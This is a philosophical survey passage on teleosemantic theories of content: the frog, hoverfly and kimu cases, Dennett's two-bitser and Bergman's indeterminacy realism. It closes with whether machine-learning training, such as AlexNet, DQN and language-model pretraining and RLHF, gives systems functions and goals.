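Millikan's own reply, from 2004 and 2009, is that the producer must have the function of making signals that correspond to what they represent. It can have this function only if it is sensitive to something that carries information about what they represent. Male hoverflies never encounter any sign of fertility, so their signal cannot represent it.

Martínez examines the test behind this reply. Millikan says that a hoverfly that casts a shadow on a male's retina is more likely than usual to be female, but a female that casts one is no more likely to be fertile than any other female. Millikan therefore concludes that the signal carries information about females but not about fertile females.

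To illustrate the dispute, suppose 1,000 small things fly past a male hoverfly: 100 female hoverflies (80 of them fertile), 100 other males and 800 other things. His detector responds to all the females, 50 of the males and 50 of the other things, for a total of 200 responses. It responds the same way to fertile and infertile females.

| Question | Among everything that passes | Among things that trigger the detector |
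|---|---|---|
| What share of hoverflies are female? | 50% (100 of 200) | 67% (100 of 150) |
| What share of females are fertile? | 80% (80 of 100) | 80% (80 of 100) |
| What share of hoverflies are fertile females? | 40% (80 of 200) | 53% (80 of 150) |
| What share of all things are fertile females? | 8% (80 of 1,000) | 40% (80 of 200) |

Millikan relies on the first two rows. Martínez replies that the last two are just as relevant, and they show that the signal does make the presence of a fertile female more likely. The proportion of fertile females stays roughly constant for biological reasons, so this is not an accident. He finds no principled reason to compare fertile females only with other females.

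Millikan suggested to Martínez in correspondence that she could accept "fertile female" as the signal's content and stop there. But the same argument applies to further conditions. If 60 of the fertile females will survive to lay eggs, the signal raises the chance that one of them is present from 6 to 30 per cent, the same fivefold increase as for fertile females. Martínez accepts that if we keep adding conditions, we will eventually reach one that the signal carries no information about, but he thinks the content will be implausibly specific long before then.

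Millikan's test also counts against her own answer for the frog. The frog's eye is not sensitive to nutrients, so once we know that something small, dark and moving is there, the signal does not make it any more likely to be food. If this comparison excludes "fertile", it should exclude "food" too. A strict test of what the producer can detect therefore leads back to Neander's view, while a lenient one allows the overly demanding contents that Millikan wanted to avoid.

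### The kimu

The philosopher Paul Pietroski's 1992 story about the kimu separates the cue from the benefit more sharply than the frog example does. The kimu are imaginary colour-blind creatures. A mutation gives some of them a mechanism that produces a brain state, B, in response to red things. These kimu enjoy the state, so every morning they climb the nearest hill to see the rising sun or some red flowers. This keeps them away from the snorf, predators that hunt in the valley at dawn, and the mutation spreads for that reason alone.

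On Millikan's theory, B represents the absence of snorf, since climbing helped only because there were no snorf at the top. Pietroski finds this implausible because today's kimu may never have seen a snorf and might not recognise one. If someone planted a red flag in the middle of a crowd of snorf, the kimu would eagerly approach it. It seems more natural to say that the kimu like to look at red things, and that this liking happened to keep their ancestors alive.

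Millikan accepted the consequence in 2000, arguing that a state need not represent the property that causes it. Tortoises cannot see that a plant is nutritious, so if states could represent only their causes, no tortoise could ever see something as food. This is a fair challenge to theories like Neander's, which imply that B represents red. But the tortoise is an easier case for Millikan, because the plant's nutrients belong to the same object as its visible features, whereas the absence of snorf is not a hidden property of a red flower.

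Price, whose theory resembles Millikan's, defends the same answer by arguing that the point of attributing contents is to make behaviour reasonable. She thinks a wish to avoid snorf is a better reason for climbing a hill than a wish to see red. The encyclopedia notes two possible replies: that wanting to see red is reason enough to climb a hill, and that scientists who study the brain may attribute contents for other purposes. Price's explanation also looks weaker when the kimu walk towards the flag, because she has to say that they are trying to avoid the snorf even as they go to join them.

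Pietroski's objection is about the content of B, not the function of the climbing. A biologist could say both that climbing hills has the function of keeping kimu away from snorf and that a kimu climbs because it wants to see something red. Only someone who derives the content from the function has to choose between these statements.

### Small dark moving food

If the low candidates leave out the benefit and the high ones leave out the cue, we could try including both. Nicholas Agar did this in 1993, proposing that the frog's target is small dark moving food. This has a good deal in its favour as an account of the strike's function, because the prey's appearance and its nutrients both helped past strikes succeed. Mentioning both therefore describes the history more fully than mentioning either alone.

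It is less clear what the addition achieves for the signal. Every strike in the worked example was at something small, dark and moving, so "small dark moving food" fits the same 900 strikes as "food", with the same average gain. The two descriptions would differ only if something unusual triggered the signal. For instance, if a brain-damaged frog snapped at a large pale grub, its signal would be correct if it means "food" but mistaken if it means "small dark moving food".

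Artiga objects to including every candidate. A dragonfly's signal would then represent a small, black, nutritious, non-poisoned, fitness-enhancing mosquito. That content is determinate, but no scientist would attribute it to the signal. Neander had pointed out that a theory on which every mental state represents that today is Tuesday would also be determinate. Agar's description is far less strange, but like Millikan, he needs a reason to include nutrients and leave out the absence of poison.

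### The kind that holds the properties together

Martínez proposes that the content is the natural kind made up of the candidate properties and whatever keeps them together, and he thinks it was a mistake to look for the right one among them. A detector for orange round things could spread only because such things were often nutritious and something in the environment kept the two properties together for many generations.

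Martínez relies on the philosopher Richard Boyd's theory that some natural kinds are clusters of properties that tend to occur together because a causal mechanism keeps them together. For Democritus, the imaginary creature that grabs orange round things, Martínez finds the content in three steps.

1. Start with the properties that explain why the detector spread, such as being orange and round and being nutritious.
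2. Find the mechanism that has kept those properties together. In this case, it is probably the reproduction of peaches.
3. Add every other property that the same mechanism keeps together with them, such as a certain kind of DNA.

The resulting cluster is the kind *peach*, so the signal means that there is a peach nearby. If an experimenter shows Democritus a cardboard orange, the signal is mistaken. Starting with a different pair of properties, such as roundness and lack of poison, would usually lead to the same kind. We no longer have to choose between the candidates, because they are all parts of one cluster.

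The recipe needs a limit on what counts as the mechanism. If the whole Earth were a single self-regulating system, the cluster it maintained would include both peaches and the planet's iron core. Martínez therefore chooses the mechanism with the smallest cluster, one that lies wholly within the cluster of every other qualifying mechanism. He admits that there may not always be such a cluster. Peaches also depend on fertile soil, oxygen and gravity, and he leaves the problem of separating these conditions from peach reproduction to further work on natural kinds.

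Martínez justifies the proposal by saying that attributing a content means giving a compressed explanation of why a representation exists. "Peach" does this well because it explains both how Democritus's ancestors could find their food and why finding it helped them.

On his account, the detector has the function of indicating peaches, but also of indicating orange round things, food and much else. He doubts that any theory of function could assign detectors a single function and still be right about hearts, beaks and wings. So even if his proposal succeeds in determining what the signal represents, what selection favoured the detector for doing remains indeterminate.

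### Artiga's synthesis

Artiga raises two objections to this proposal. One is that it does not exclude nearer causes, such as patterns of light on the retina, which also occurred together with peaches and so could belong to the cluster. The other is that animals may represent things that do not form natural kinds of Boyd's sort, such as redness. The theory must then either take a doubtful view of what those things are, or cover only some representations and leave the rest to a second theory.

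Artiga therefore combines Martínez's idea with Millikan's theory. He first lists the properties that we must mention in the least detailed explanation of how the consumer succeeded. This excludes the light, which mattered only because it helped to produce the signal. He then takes the content to be the property on the list that best explains why the others tend to occur together.

He illustrates this relation with cystic fibrosis, an inherited disease. It explains why a patient has both inflamed lungs and fertility problems, but neither explains why the patient has the disease. Similarly, if dragonflies ate only mosquitoes, being a mosquito would explain why the prey was small, winged and nutritious, but being small would not explain why it was nutritious or had wings. The dragonfly's signal would therefore represent a mosquito.

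Artiga's best example may be the honeybee. Thirsty foragers collect water from ponds and streams and bring it back to the hive, where other bees spread it around. As it evaporates, it cools the nest. Selection favoured this behaviour because the substance was liquid, evaporated and cooled the nest. Being H₂O explains all of these properties, so the bee's brain state represents water, which is also what biologists say the bees are looking for. This conclusion does not depend on whether water is a natural kind in Boyd's sense.

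It is less clear that "mosquito" belongs on the first list, and the second step can only choose a property from that list. Millikan thinks that a frog's consumer needs food of whatever species, and we can explain how a dragonfly fed itself without naming the species it ate. If so, the least detailed explanation mentions something like "nutritious and small enough to catch", and "mosquito" is not on the list. Artiga holds that some useful explanations of the predator's success do mention mosquitoes. That seems true, but under the theory a property belongs on the list only if the explanation *must* mention it.

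### A mixed diet

Agar's description easily covers a frog that eats several species, because flies and beetles are both small dark moving food.

Martínez's recipe requires a mechanism that accounts for enough past cases, but he doesn't say how many are enough. In the worked example, 700 of the 900 edible insects were flies. If that is enough, the signal means "fly", and a frog that catches a nutritious beetle has made a mistake. If not, we need a mechanism that covers all the prey. The shared ancestry of insects might count as one, and the signal would then mean "insect". But frogs also eat worms, so we might need a still broader group of animals, and the broader the group, the less its members share that would explain why they look alike to a frog.

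Artiga considers this problem because real dragonflies eat aphids, leafhoppers and many other insects besides mosquitoes. Being a mosquito explains why some of the prey was nutritious, and being an aphid explains why some of the rest was, but neither property explains both. He concludes that the signal represents "an aphid or a mosquito or a leafhopper", and so on for the other insects in the diet. He thinks "bug" is a reasonable approximation in English if the list is long enough.

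The difference between the list and the approximation could matter. Suppose an edible insect from another continent arrives at the pond, and the dragonflies thrive on it. Each time they catch one, their signal is mistaken if its content is the list, but correct if its content is "bug". But when Artiga discussed dragonflies that eat only mosquitoes, he rejected "bug" because many bugs have no wings, so being a bug does not explain why the prey could fly. "Food" would also cover the new insect, but his second step excludes "food" because being nutritious does not explain why the prey was small or had wings.

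### When no kind links the cue to the benefit

In other cases, there is no natural kind. Dretske's marine bacteria follow the local magnetic field to water with little oxygen. The direction of the field and the scarcity of oxygen in the mud have unrelated causes, and no kind of thing has both properties the way peaches have both colour and nutrients. Martínez offers his recipe only as one sufficient way for a state to have content, so the bacteria are not a counterexample, but we cannot use it to determine what their magnetosomes represent.

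A description like Agar's still works, since it can join two unrelated properties. The bacteria's target would be water with little oxygen that lies along the local field. If a bar magnet leads them upwards, their internal state is mistaken. Artiga's theory also gives an answer, but only by reverting to Millikan's. The bacteria needed water with little oxygen, and the field mattered only because it turned them in the right direction. That leaves one property on the list, so the second step has nothing to explain.

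The kimu's climbing likewise succeeded because there were no snorf on the hill, and redness mattered only because it made them climb. Artiga's theory therefore seems to imply, as Millikan's does, that a kimu looking at a red flower represents the absence of snorf, even though it has never seen one.

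## Could there be no single right answer?

Some philosophers doubt that any rule will single out one candidate function, and argue that a theory which leaves several candidates may be describing the frog correctly. They make three claims that are easy to confuse:

- The strike has several functions, and all of them are real.
- There is no fact about which candidate is *the* function.
- Which candidate is right depends on what someone is trying to explain.

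Suppose a dropped match and a dry summer together caused a grass fire. There is no further fact about which was *the* cause. A police officer will mention the match and a meteorologist the drought, but their interests did not make either one contribute to the fire. Similarly, a biologist's purposes uncontroversially affect which function is worth mentioning, but the claim that they affect which functions a trait has is much more controversial.

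### A description for each science

Goode and Griffiths criticised the counterfactual test for forcing a choice between correct descriptions. They thought that different sciences need different descriptions. According to Artiga, they held that neuroanatomists can say the frog's signal represents moving black dots, ecologists that it represents flies, and population geneticists that it represents fitness-enhancing things. Goode and Griffiths called this "a genuine indeterminacy but a harmless one".

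Artiga objects that what the frog represents would then depend on the observer's purposes. Those purposes are themselves thoughts, so the account of content would be circular. Artiga concedes that this will not trouble someone who already thinks the project is hopeless.

The objection succeeds if scientists' purposes give the signal its content, but not if the frog's history makes all three descriptions true and scientists only choose which to use. The second reading fits Goode and Griffiths' claim that selection can favour a trait under several descriptions at once. But it gives the signal three contents, and an inedible pellet matches only one of them, so Goode and Griffiths still need to show that the indeterminacy is harmless.

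### The two-bitser

Dennett (1988), in *Evolution, Error and Intentionality*, argues that there is sometimes no fact about what a trait is for. His main example is the coin detector in an American soft-drink machine, which he calls a "two-bitser" after the slang for a quarter. Inserting a quarter usually puts the detector into a certain state, Q, but some worthless slugs also put it into Q, and some genuine quarters do not.

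According to Dennett, accepting a slug counts as a mistake only because the device's designers, owners and users want it to detect quarters. Otherwise, we could equally call it a detector of quarters and slugs. If slugs became common, the owners might pay for a more sensitive device, but no device is foolproof, and at some point further improvements would cost more than they saved.

Now suppose someone installs the detector in Panama, in a machine that takes quarter-balboas. These coins look different from US quarters but have the same weight, thickness, diameter and composition. The detector goes into the same physical state for the same objects as before, but in this machine quarter-balboas are the right coins and a US quarter counts as a slug.

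Dennett applies the same reasoning to animals and people. Natural selection designed them, but when we try to read its purposes, "there is no text to be interpreted". He concludes that if more than one interpretation of a function is well supported, there is no fact about which is right, or about what the corresponding internal state means.

The move to Panama doesn't establish this on its own, because the owners' intentions make clear what the machine is for in each country. It shows that a device's function depends on more than its physical structure, which selected-effects theorists already accept. A closer parallel to the frog would be an American owner who wanted the machine to take quarters and to take money, and had never had to distinguish the two aims. When the first balboa arrived, the owner's earlier intentions might not settle whether accepting it was a mistake.

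Dennett has another example that is more like this. Members of an imaginary tribe use the word "glug" for an explosive gas they sometimes find in their marshes. All the glug they have met was methane. Visitors then show them acetylene, which like methane is a gaseous hydrocarbon, and they call it glug. Whether they are mistaken depends on whether "glug" means methane or gaseous hydrocarbon. Both seem to be natural kinds, so the laws of nature do not settle which it means. The tribe knows little chemistry, and nothing in its past behaviour or present dispositions settles it either.

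In *Reading Mother Nature's Mind*, Millikan asks why she and Dennett disagree about meaning when both think natural selection is important for understanding the mind. She focuses on two stances he describes. We take the design stance towards something when we assume it works as designed, and the intentional stance when we treat it as having beliefs and purposes. Dennett considers the intentional stance more basic, so on his view we have to interpret even nature's designs, and interpretation always leaves some freedom.

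A selected-effects theorist can reject this, since what caused past frogs to succeed doesn't depend on anyone's interpretation. But even when we know all the causes, there are still several candidates for what the frog's trait was selected to do, so this reply answers only one argument for indeterminacy.

### Papineau's changing view

In 1998, Papineau reached a similar conclusion about the frog without relying on interpretation. He noticed that Fodor, Millikan and Neander disagreed about what content a good theory would give the signal, so they had no agreed answer to test their theories against. He suspected that this was because there was no fact to discover.

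Some philosophers think a theory of content should begin with simple animals, because a theory that fails for frogs is unlikely to work for people. Papineau replied that the frog's traits have functions, but not the kind that determine content. He thought only states in a mind with beliefs and desires have definite contents, because only desires provide specific aims.

In *Is Representation Rife?*, Papineau was no longer sure that only desires could provide specific aims. He suggested that the frog's signal might mean "fly" to the system that catches prey, "stomach filler" to the larger system that also swallows it, and "nutrient source" to the still larger system that digests it. He argued that we attribute contents to keep track of when behaviour will have certain results, and that we may be interested in several of these. In that case, we should specify which system we mean.

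This proposal is less vulnerable to Artiga's objection, because the systems are parts of the frog and have their functions regardless of who studies them. But Papineau saw that it could also apply to people. Someone's beliefs about possible sexual partners would become beliefs about possible co-parents if we treated them as part of a larger system for conceiving children. He said that to keep human mental content definite, we have to insist that only the belief-desire system counts. By 2016 he had settled on a single system for the frog too, the one that catches prey.

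### Bergman's case for accepting the ambiguity

Dretske and the philosopher Nicholas Shea had also suggested tolerating some indeterminacy, but Bergman says that earlier writers did not argue for it at length. In his 2021 paper, he defends what he calls indeterminacy realism, the view that some representations have indeterminate contents. If so, a theory that implies indeterminacy in those cases is correct about them.

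Bergman first distinguishes this from a more destructive kind of indeterminacy, which the philosopher Saul Kripke described in discussing Wittgenstein. Suppose someone has only ever added numbers smaller than 57. Her answers fit the rule for addition, but they also fit a rule that gives the same results for those numbers and different results for larger ones. If only her past answers determine what she means by "plus", then any future answer fits some rule she has followed, and "plus" has no meaning.

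Vague words do not have this problem. No exact number of hairs separates bald men from the rest, but it is wrong to call a man with a full head of hair bald. Bergman argues that the frog's signal is similarly constrained, because its history allows only a limited range of candidates, which we can order from low to high.

He imagines a sentence with the same ambiguity as the signal. Whether the sentence means that there is a fly over there or that there is a small dark moving thing over there is indeterminate. The sentence would be an imperfect way to communicate, but a talking frog that heard it could still decide what to do.

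This shows at most that we could tolerate indeterminacy. Bergman argues that it actually exists, starting from the lack of agreement that Papineau noticed. Philosophers cannot choose a theory by checking whether it gives the frog's signal the right content, because they disagree about what the right content is. They also rely on two general ideas about content that conflict here. The idea that content should make sense of an animal's behaviour favours high candidates, while the idea that it should reflect what the animal can tell apart favours low ones.

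Yet nobody thinks the signal represents pellets or distant helicopters. Bergman's explanation is that each serious candidate describes a real condition the signal is supposed to meet, and philosophers are arguing about which condition to call "the content". He would apply the term to all of them.

The philosopher Donald Davidson also accepted that several interpretations of a person can be correct. But he thought each was a complete description of the same state of mind, much as we can give the same temperature in Celsius or Fahrenheit. On Bergman's view, a description that mentions only one of the signal's contents is incomplete.

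Disagreement alone is weak evidence of indeterminacy, since philosophers often disagree about questions that have definite answers, and many who judged the frog case had theories to defend. Bergman's argument is stronger because the disputed answers correspond to conditions that helped past frogs succeed. We could have predicted the main answers from the frog's history without knowing about the debate.

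### Two tests for an indeterminate theory

In his 2024 paper, Bergman calls the set of contents that a theory assigns to a representation its "indeterminacy profile". He illustrates the idea with a deliberately crude theory on which a thought represents every fact that helped to cause it. His mother's height helped to cause his thought that she is tall, and so did his visit to his parents for Christmas, which prompted him to think about it. The theory therefore puts both facts in the thought's profile. It excludes the fact that Neil Armstrong was the first man on the moon, which presumably had no part in causing the thought.

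This profile has limits, but it is obviously wrong, so a limited set of candidates is not enough to make an indeterminate theory acceptable. Bergman proposes two tests, which he thinks we should apply to determinate theories as well:

- Theoretical adequacy: the contents must do what we expect contents to do. They should set a standard that a representation can fail to meet, make sense of the behaviour it produces, and pick out something it carries information about.
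- Extensional adequacy: the theory must account for the contents that people actually attribute, either by agreeing with them or by explaining why people attribute them.

Bergman thinks an indeterminate profile can set standards because each candidate sets its own standard. A strike at an insect resembles past successes in more respects than a strike at a speck of dirt does, so correctness comes in degrees and depends on the respect considered. One objection is that to be correct is to be true, and truth does not come in degrees. Bergman replies that truth may belong to propositions rather than representations, and that one representation may be associated with several propositions. He admits that he would then need to explain how people use sentences to call things true if a sentence can have several contents.

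He argues that the whole profile explains behaviour and information better than any single content. In the worked example, the signal was a more reliable sign of small dark moving things than of food, but the frog gained more from striking when there was food. Someone who knows both facts understands the signal better than someone who knows only one. The profile can include both candidates because they are compatible, whereas a signal could not indicate both that an insect was there and that none was.

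The test of extensional adequacy is harder to pass, because scientists who study perception usually attribute one content to a state, not a set of contents. Bergman suggests that they are using a convenient shorthand. He adapts this idea from the philosopher Frances Egan, who thinks attributions of content are practical tools and do not describe an independent reality. Bergman thinks they partly describe one. Scientists will tend to mention food when they study how frogs feed, and specks when they study how frogs process information. This is close to Goode and Griffiths' view, except that for Bergman a scientist's purposes explain only which content the scientist mentions.

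Bergman's simple version of teleosemantics also allows contents that hardly anyone accepts, such as an image on the frog's retina. He does not decide whether to accept these contents or add a condition that excludes them. This is a serious gap, because if he adds a condition to exclude the retinal image, his opponents can ask why a further condition should not exclude all but one of the remaining contents.

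The 2024 paper also withdraws most of the support that Bergman had drawn from vagueness. To treat "my mother is tall" as indeterminate in his sense, we would give it a profile containing "at least 179.9 cm tall", "at least 180.0 cm tall", "at least 180.1 cm tall" and so on. But a profile either contains a candidate or does not, so the candidates would stop at an exact height, which seems as arbitrary as an exact boundary between tall people and everyone else.

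Bergman now prefers an explanation based on Millikan's work. People keep using a word like "tall" because it helps them communicate about things that are close enough to a clear example. How close they must be depends on the context and has no definite limit, so it is unclear whether "at least 180.0 cm tall" meets the condition for being what "tall" means. In the frog's case, "speck" and "insect" both clearly meet the theory's condition for being what the signal represents.

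The example of the talking frog survives this change, because it depends only on the sentence being useful despite its ambiguity.

### Whether human thoughts are indeterminate too

Many people will accept that a frog's signal has several contents but not that their own beliefs do. Believing that there is a fly in your soup is different from believing that there is something small and dark in it. Artiga attributes to Price the worry that if we accept indeterminacy in frogs, it will be hard to avoid accepting it in more complex animals. Rosenberg accepts that human thoughts have no definite content, but most philosophers would see this as a reason to reject a theory that implies it.

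Bergman replies that the frog's signal is indeterminate because it links one kind of stimulus to one kind of behaviour. Human beliefs take part in inference, so they can have many different causes and effects.

Someone might come to believe that there is a fly in the kitchen by seeing it, hearing it buzz or being told. Since no single appearance normally produces the belief, there is no obvious candidate at the level of appearances. A list of cues won't work either because, as Dretske argues, people can learn new ones.

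Bergman imagines a frog that learns to ignore small dark moving things when they follow the pop of an airgun. If its signal meant "small dark moving thing", the frog would now be missing things the signal represents, even though it had become better at feeding. It seems more natural to say that the signal meant "fly" or "food" all along and that the frog has become better at recognising it. Schulte suggested to Bergman that the signal's content might instead change as the frog learns, and Bergman leaves this open.

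The variety of a belief's causes rules out low candidates for its content, but it doesn't help to choose between "fly", "food" and more demanding high ones. Bergman chooses between these by looking at the effects of beliefs. Someone who believes there is a fly in the kitchen might swat it, cover the cake or catch it to feed a pet frog. All three plans require a fly, but only the last depends on its nutritional value. Bergman identifies the content of a belief with the condition that normally has to hold for any use of the belief to succeed.

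This resembles Papineau's account, on which a true belief ensures that acting on it will satisfy the person's desires. Bergman thinks a true belief need not guarantee this. He also avoids Papineau's assumption, which Schulte has questioned, that we can first establish what desires are for. As a result, his argument covers only beliefs, and he acknowledges that he has not dealt with the same problem for desires.

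He calls the argument "somewhat impressionistic", and it has difficulty with beliefs that nobody could use. Bergman reports Martínez's example of the belief that there was food in the Pinatubo volcano while it was erupting. Nobody could have got the food by acting on this belief. Successful beliefs about food in ordinary places fit many rules for what the belief about the volcano represents, just as small sums fit many rules for "plus". Bergman expects teleosemantics to solve this problem but does not say how.

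The members of Dennett's tribe might use their beliefs about glug to avoid explosions, choose a route through the marsh and warn their children, but none of these uses requires the gas to be methane rather than some other explosive hydrocarbon. Inference therefore narrows the content of their beliefs without necessarily reducing it to one candidate. This seems tolerable, because the remaining candidates differ only in ways the tribe has never had reason to notice. People who believe there is a fly in their soup can usually tell flies from other small dark things, so their beliefs would not be indeterminate in the way the frog's signal is.

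### When a mistake is still a mistake

If several candidates are equally good, we can call a signal mistaken without qualification only when it is mistaken on all of them. The table applies this to four things a frog might snap at. In the last case, the frog has the kind of brain damage that makes frogs snap at an experimenter's hand.

| What the frog snaps at | "Small dark moving thing" | "Fly" | "Food" | Verdict without qualification |
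|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edible fly | correct | correct | correct | correct |
| Edible beetle | correct | mistaken | correct | none |
| Airgun pellet | correct | mistaken | mistaken | none |
| Experimenter's hand | mistaken | mistaken | mistaken | mistaken |

Teleosemantics can therefore still explain some misrepresentation, but not in the case philosophers have discussed most, where a healthy frog snaps at a pellet. We can say that the frog was right about the speck and wrong about the food, but there is no further answer to whether it made a mistake. Neander and Millikan would each be partly right about the pellet, but wrong to reject the other's verdict.

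The same limit applies to the functions of other traits. If the haemoglobin in one of Neander's antelopes cannot take up oxygen, it produces none of the later benefits either, so it performs none of the candidate functions. But we cannot say without qualification whether healthy haemoglobin is performing its function in the antelope at the lowland zoo.

When effects form a chain like this, a trait that does not produce the first effect fails to perform any of its candidate functions. Under Neander's rule, that same failure is the malfunction. A vet could therefore diagnose defective haemoglobin without deciding whether its function is to take up oxygen or to give the antelope access to high pasture.

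## Does training a machine give it functions as selection does?

Philosophers developed the selected-effects theory to explain the parts of organisms, but some now apply it to machines that learn. Training keeps the settings that produce good results and changes the ones that produce bad ones, so we may be able to explain a trained machine's parts by their past effects, as we explain hearts. But machines do not reproduce, and training usually alters a single machine, not a population.

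### How training works

An artificial neural network turns an input into an output through a long series of simple calculations. The calculations depend on numbers called parameters or weights, and a large network has billions of them. Engineers let a training program adjust these numbers, usually from random starting values, rather than choosing them by hand.

The philosopher Patrick Butlin describes the process for AlexNet, an influential image classifier from 2012. As Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, explains, AlexNet's task is to assign each image to one of 1,000 categories. Training repeats four steps:

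1. The program gives the network an image, such as a photograph of a panda.
2. The network produces a probability for each category.
3. The program compares these probabilities with the correct label and calculates the error.
4. The program changes each weight slightly, in the direction that would have reduced the error.

The method used in the last step is called gradient descent, and its rule is simple:

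new weight = old weight − step size × slope

The slope is how fast the error grows as the weight increases. If raising a weight by 0.01 would raise the error by 0.02, the slope is 2. With a step size of 0.001, the program lowers that weight by 0.002. It adjusts all the other weights in the same way, then repeats the process with more images. Eventually, photographs of pandas produce a characteristic pattern of activity inside the network, and that pattern causes the answer "panda".

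### Training compared with natural selection

Butlin matches the elements of learning with those of natural selection, though he warns that the analogy is imperfect. The first five rows of the table follow his comparison.

| | Natural selection | Training |
|---|---|---|
| What changes | a population | one network |
| What persists or disappears | traits of organisms | combinations of weights, and the behaviour they produce |
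| Input | the environment facing a new generation | an image, a text or the state of a game |
| Output | the effects of traits on the environment | the network's response |
| Feedback | number of offspring | a correct label or a reward |
| Source of new variants | mutation and recombination, whether or not they help | changes calculated to reduce the error |

The difference in the last row is large. In natural selection, rival variants have to exist before one can do better than another. Gradient descent compares a network with slightly different networks that never exist, by calculating how they would have performed. The final weights therefore did not outcompete existing rivals, whereas Buller's conditions for selection require organisms that differ in the trait.

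Training preserves the distinction between selection for and selection of. Suppose a group of nodes becomes active whenever the network receives a picture of a panda, but no connection leads from these nodes to the output. The weights that produce this activity don't affect the output, so their slope is zero and training doesn't change them, however closely the activity correlates with pandas. Training responds only to what affects the output, just as selection favoured hearts because they pumped blood, not because they made a thumping sound.

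### Whether functions require copying

On Neander's definition, a trait's function is something that contributed to the fitness of its owner's ancestors. A neural network has no ancestors in this sense, so its parts have no functions under this definition.

Garson (2016) thinks the requirement of reproduction is arbitrary. *A generalized selected effects theory of function* proposes that a trait's function is the activity that caused its differential reproduction or differential retention in a population. Neurons do not have offspring, but some last longer than others because of what they do, and Garson thinks this can give them new functions. He says the same about trial and error. If an infant keeps using a piercing cry because it brings its father more reliably than a quieter one, the cry has acquired a function.

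The standard objection is that soft rocks on a beach erode and hard ones remain, yet withstanding erosion is not the function of a rock's hardness. Garson answered that selection requires a population whose members affect one another's chances of lasting, and one rock's erosion does not affect another's. Critics then imagined rocks in a tumbler, where they grind one another down. Garson accepts that Schulte's version of this example requires a substantial revision of his theory.

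A network would probably meet his original requirement. Its parts affect one another's chances of being retained, because once some of them produce the right answer, the error is small and training does little to change the rest. But rocks in a tumbler also meet that requirement, so it can't explain why the network is a better candidate for having functions. A more relevant difference is that erosion only removes rocks, whereas training builds complicated structures through many small improvements. Butlin similarly says that learning from feedback, like natural selection, can produce complex and cumulative adaptations.

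*Populations of Neurons and Rocks?* (2023) raises a different objection, that persistence explains why one individual lasted longer than others but not why a trait spread through a population. The paper concludes that we should distinguish the two. This seems right about a rock that merely survives, but less clearly right about a network, because we want to explain why the network has a certain part, not why it still exists.

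Trained networks might have functions even if functions depend on copying. The philosopher Brandon Conley relies on Millikan's distinction between direct functions, which require something like reproduction, and derived functions, which a thing gets from whatever produced it. A connection in the brain can have a derived function if the mechanism that shaped it has the direct function of shaping such connections. Similarly, engineers copy training methods that have worked well, so a method could have the direct function of producing accurate networks, and the parts of those networks could have derived functions.

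Nicholas Shea reaches the same result without a single general definition of function. Butlin reports that Shea wanted to avoid assigning a function to everything that persists because of its effects. A gas hose may go on leaking because the fumes overcome everyone who comes to fix it, but poisoning people is not the leak's function. Shea therefore lists the processes that confer functions, including natural selection and learning from feedback. He includes learning because it too produces systems that can reliably bring about an outcome in varied conditions, often by using representations. Butlin adds that learning processes come from natural selection or design, so they already have functions.

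### Functions for parts and goals for whole systems

If training can give functions to a network's parts, it might also give the whole network a goal. Butlin thinks only some kinds of training do this.

Butlin starts from Dretske's theory of action, on which a bird that has learned to eat red pellets is acting when it eats one. The bird has an internal state that correlates with red pellets, and it learned to peck when in that state partly because of the correlation. AlexNet meets the same conditions, since it learned to output "panda" when in a state that correlates with pictures of pandas. But Butlin thinks AlexNet pursues no goal. It has the function of classifying images, but having a function isn't enough to make something an agent, since hearts have functions and aren't agents.

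AlexNet was trained by supervised learning, in which the feedback specifies the correct output and the system's answer has no effect on the next input. Butlin contrasts it with DQN, a reinforcement learning system that learned to play Atari video games at a human level in 2015. DQN's inputs were the pixels on the screen, and its reward was the game score. The score did not specify the correct move, and each move affected what appeared on the screen next.

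A move may earn no points immediately but make it possible to earn many later. DQN therefore estimates a quantity Q(s, a), the total reward to expect after taking action a in state s. After each move, the training program adjusts the estimate in the direction of this error:

R + γQ(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)

Here R is the reward just received, and Q(s′, a′) is the estimated total reward if the system makes its best available move next. The number γ discounts later rewards.

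Suppose a game begins in a room with a coin and a door. Taking the coin earns 1 point and ends the game. Going through the door earns nothing, but the next room contains treasure worth 10 points, and taking it also ends the game. All estimates start at zero, γ is 0.9, and the program corrects each estimate by the full error.

- The system takes the treasure. The error is 10 + 0 − 0 = 10, so the estimate for taking the treasure becomes 10.
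- In a later game, it goes through the door again. The error is 0 + 0.9 × 10 − 0 = 9, so the estimate for the door becomes 9.
- In another game, it takes the coin. The error is 1 + 0 − 0 = 1, so the estimate for the coin becomes 1.

The system will now choose the door over the coin, although only the coin earns points immediately. Butlin calls such behaviour instrumental, because the system produces it for its contribution to later reward. AlexNet could not learn anything similar, because its training never connects an answer with what happens afterwards.

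Butlin concludes that an entity is an agent, and so has goals, if and only if it has learned to produce some of its outputs selectively, through a process sensitive to their instrumental value. The process must use information about how outputs affect later inputs, and it must have the function of promoting some kind of feedback, such as reward, over a whole episode of interaction. We can then explain a network's parts by what they did, and some of the system's actions by how such actions tend to increase reward.

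A system that learns from reward in a bandit problem does not qualify. It repeatedly chooses between options, like a gambler choosing between slot machines, and has to learn which one gives the most reward. Its choices do not change the situation it faces next, so it has no instrumental relationships to exploit.

Butlin's account also makes goals depend on history. Engineers could record an expert system's moves and use supervised learning to train a second network to reproduce them. The two might play identically, but on Butlin's view only the original is an agent, because the imitator's training depended only on whether its moves matched the recording. On the same view, a system that learned by reinforcement remains an agent after engineers freeze its weights so that it can no longer learn.

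This is what a selected-effects theorist should expect, since on that theory an exact copy of a heart that came together by chance would have no function. But it limits what we can infer from a system's having goals in Butlin's sense. To predict the next move, we can treat the original and the imitator alike. Butlin's account gives a standard for judging a system's actions. He says that he is not describing what it is for a person to have a goal in mind, or for an animal to pursue a goal instead of acting by habit. The learned goal that the system steers towards in a new situation might differ from the goal his account assigns to it.

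### Language models and reinforcement learning

A large language model first learns to predict text, in a stage called pretraining. It receives a passage and assigns probabilities to the possible next tokens, which are words or parts of words. The training program then compares these probabilities with the actual next token. This resembles AlexNet's training because the feedback specifies the correct output and the model's predictions do not affect its later inputs.

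Butlin therefore concluded that models with only this training are not agents. He noted that the way people use them makes this easy to miss. To write a long answer, a model adds each token it produces to its input, so choosing a token for its effect on later ones would be useful. But pretraining never rewarded the model for doing so. The model is more like the imitator because it learned to continue texts by people who had goals.

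Most chatbots then go through reinforcement learning from human feedback. People rank several answers to the same prompt. Engineers train a second network to predict the rankings, and adjust the language model so that its answers score well with that network.

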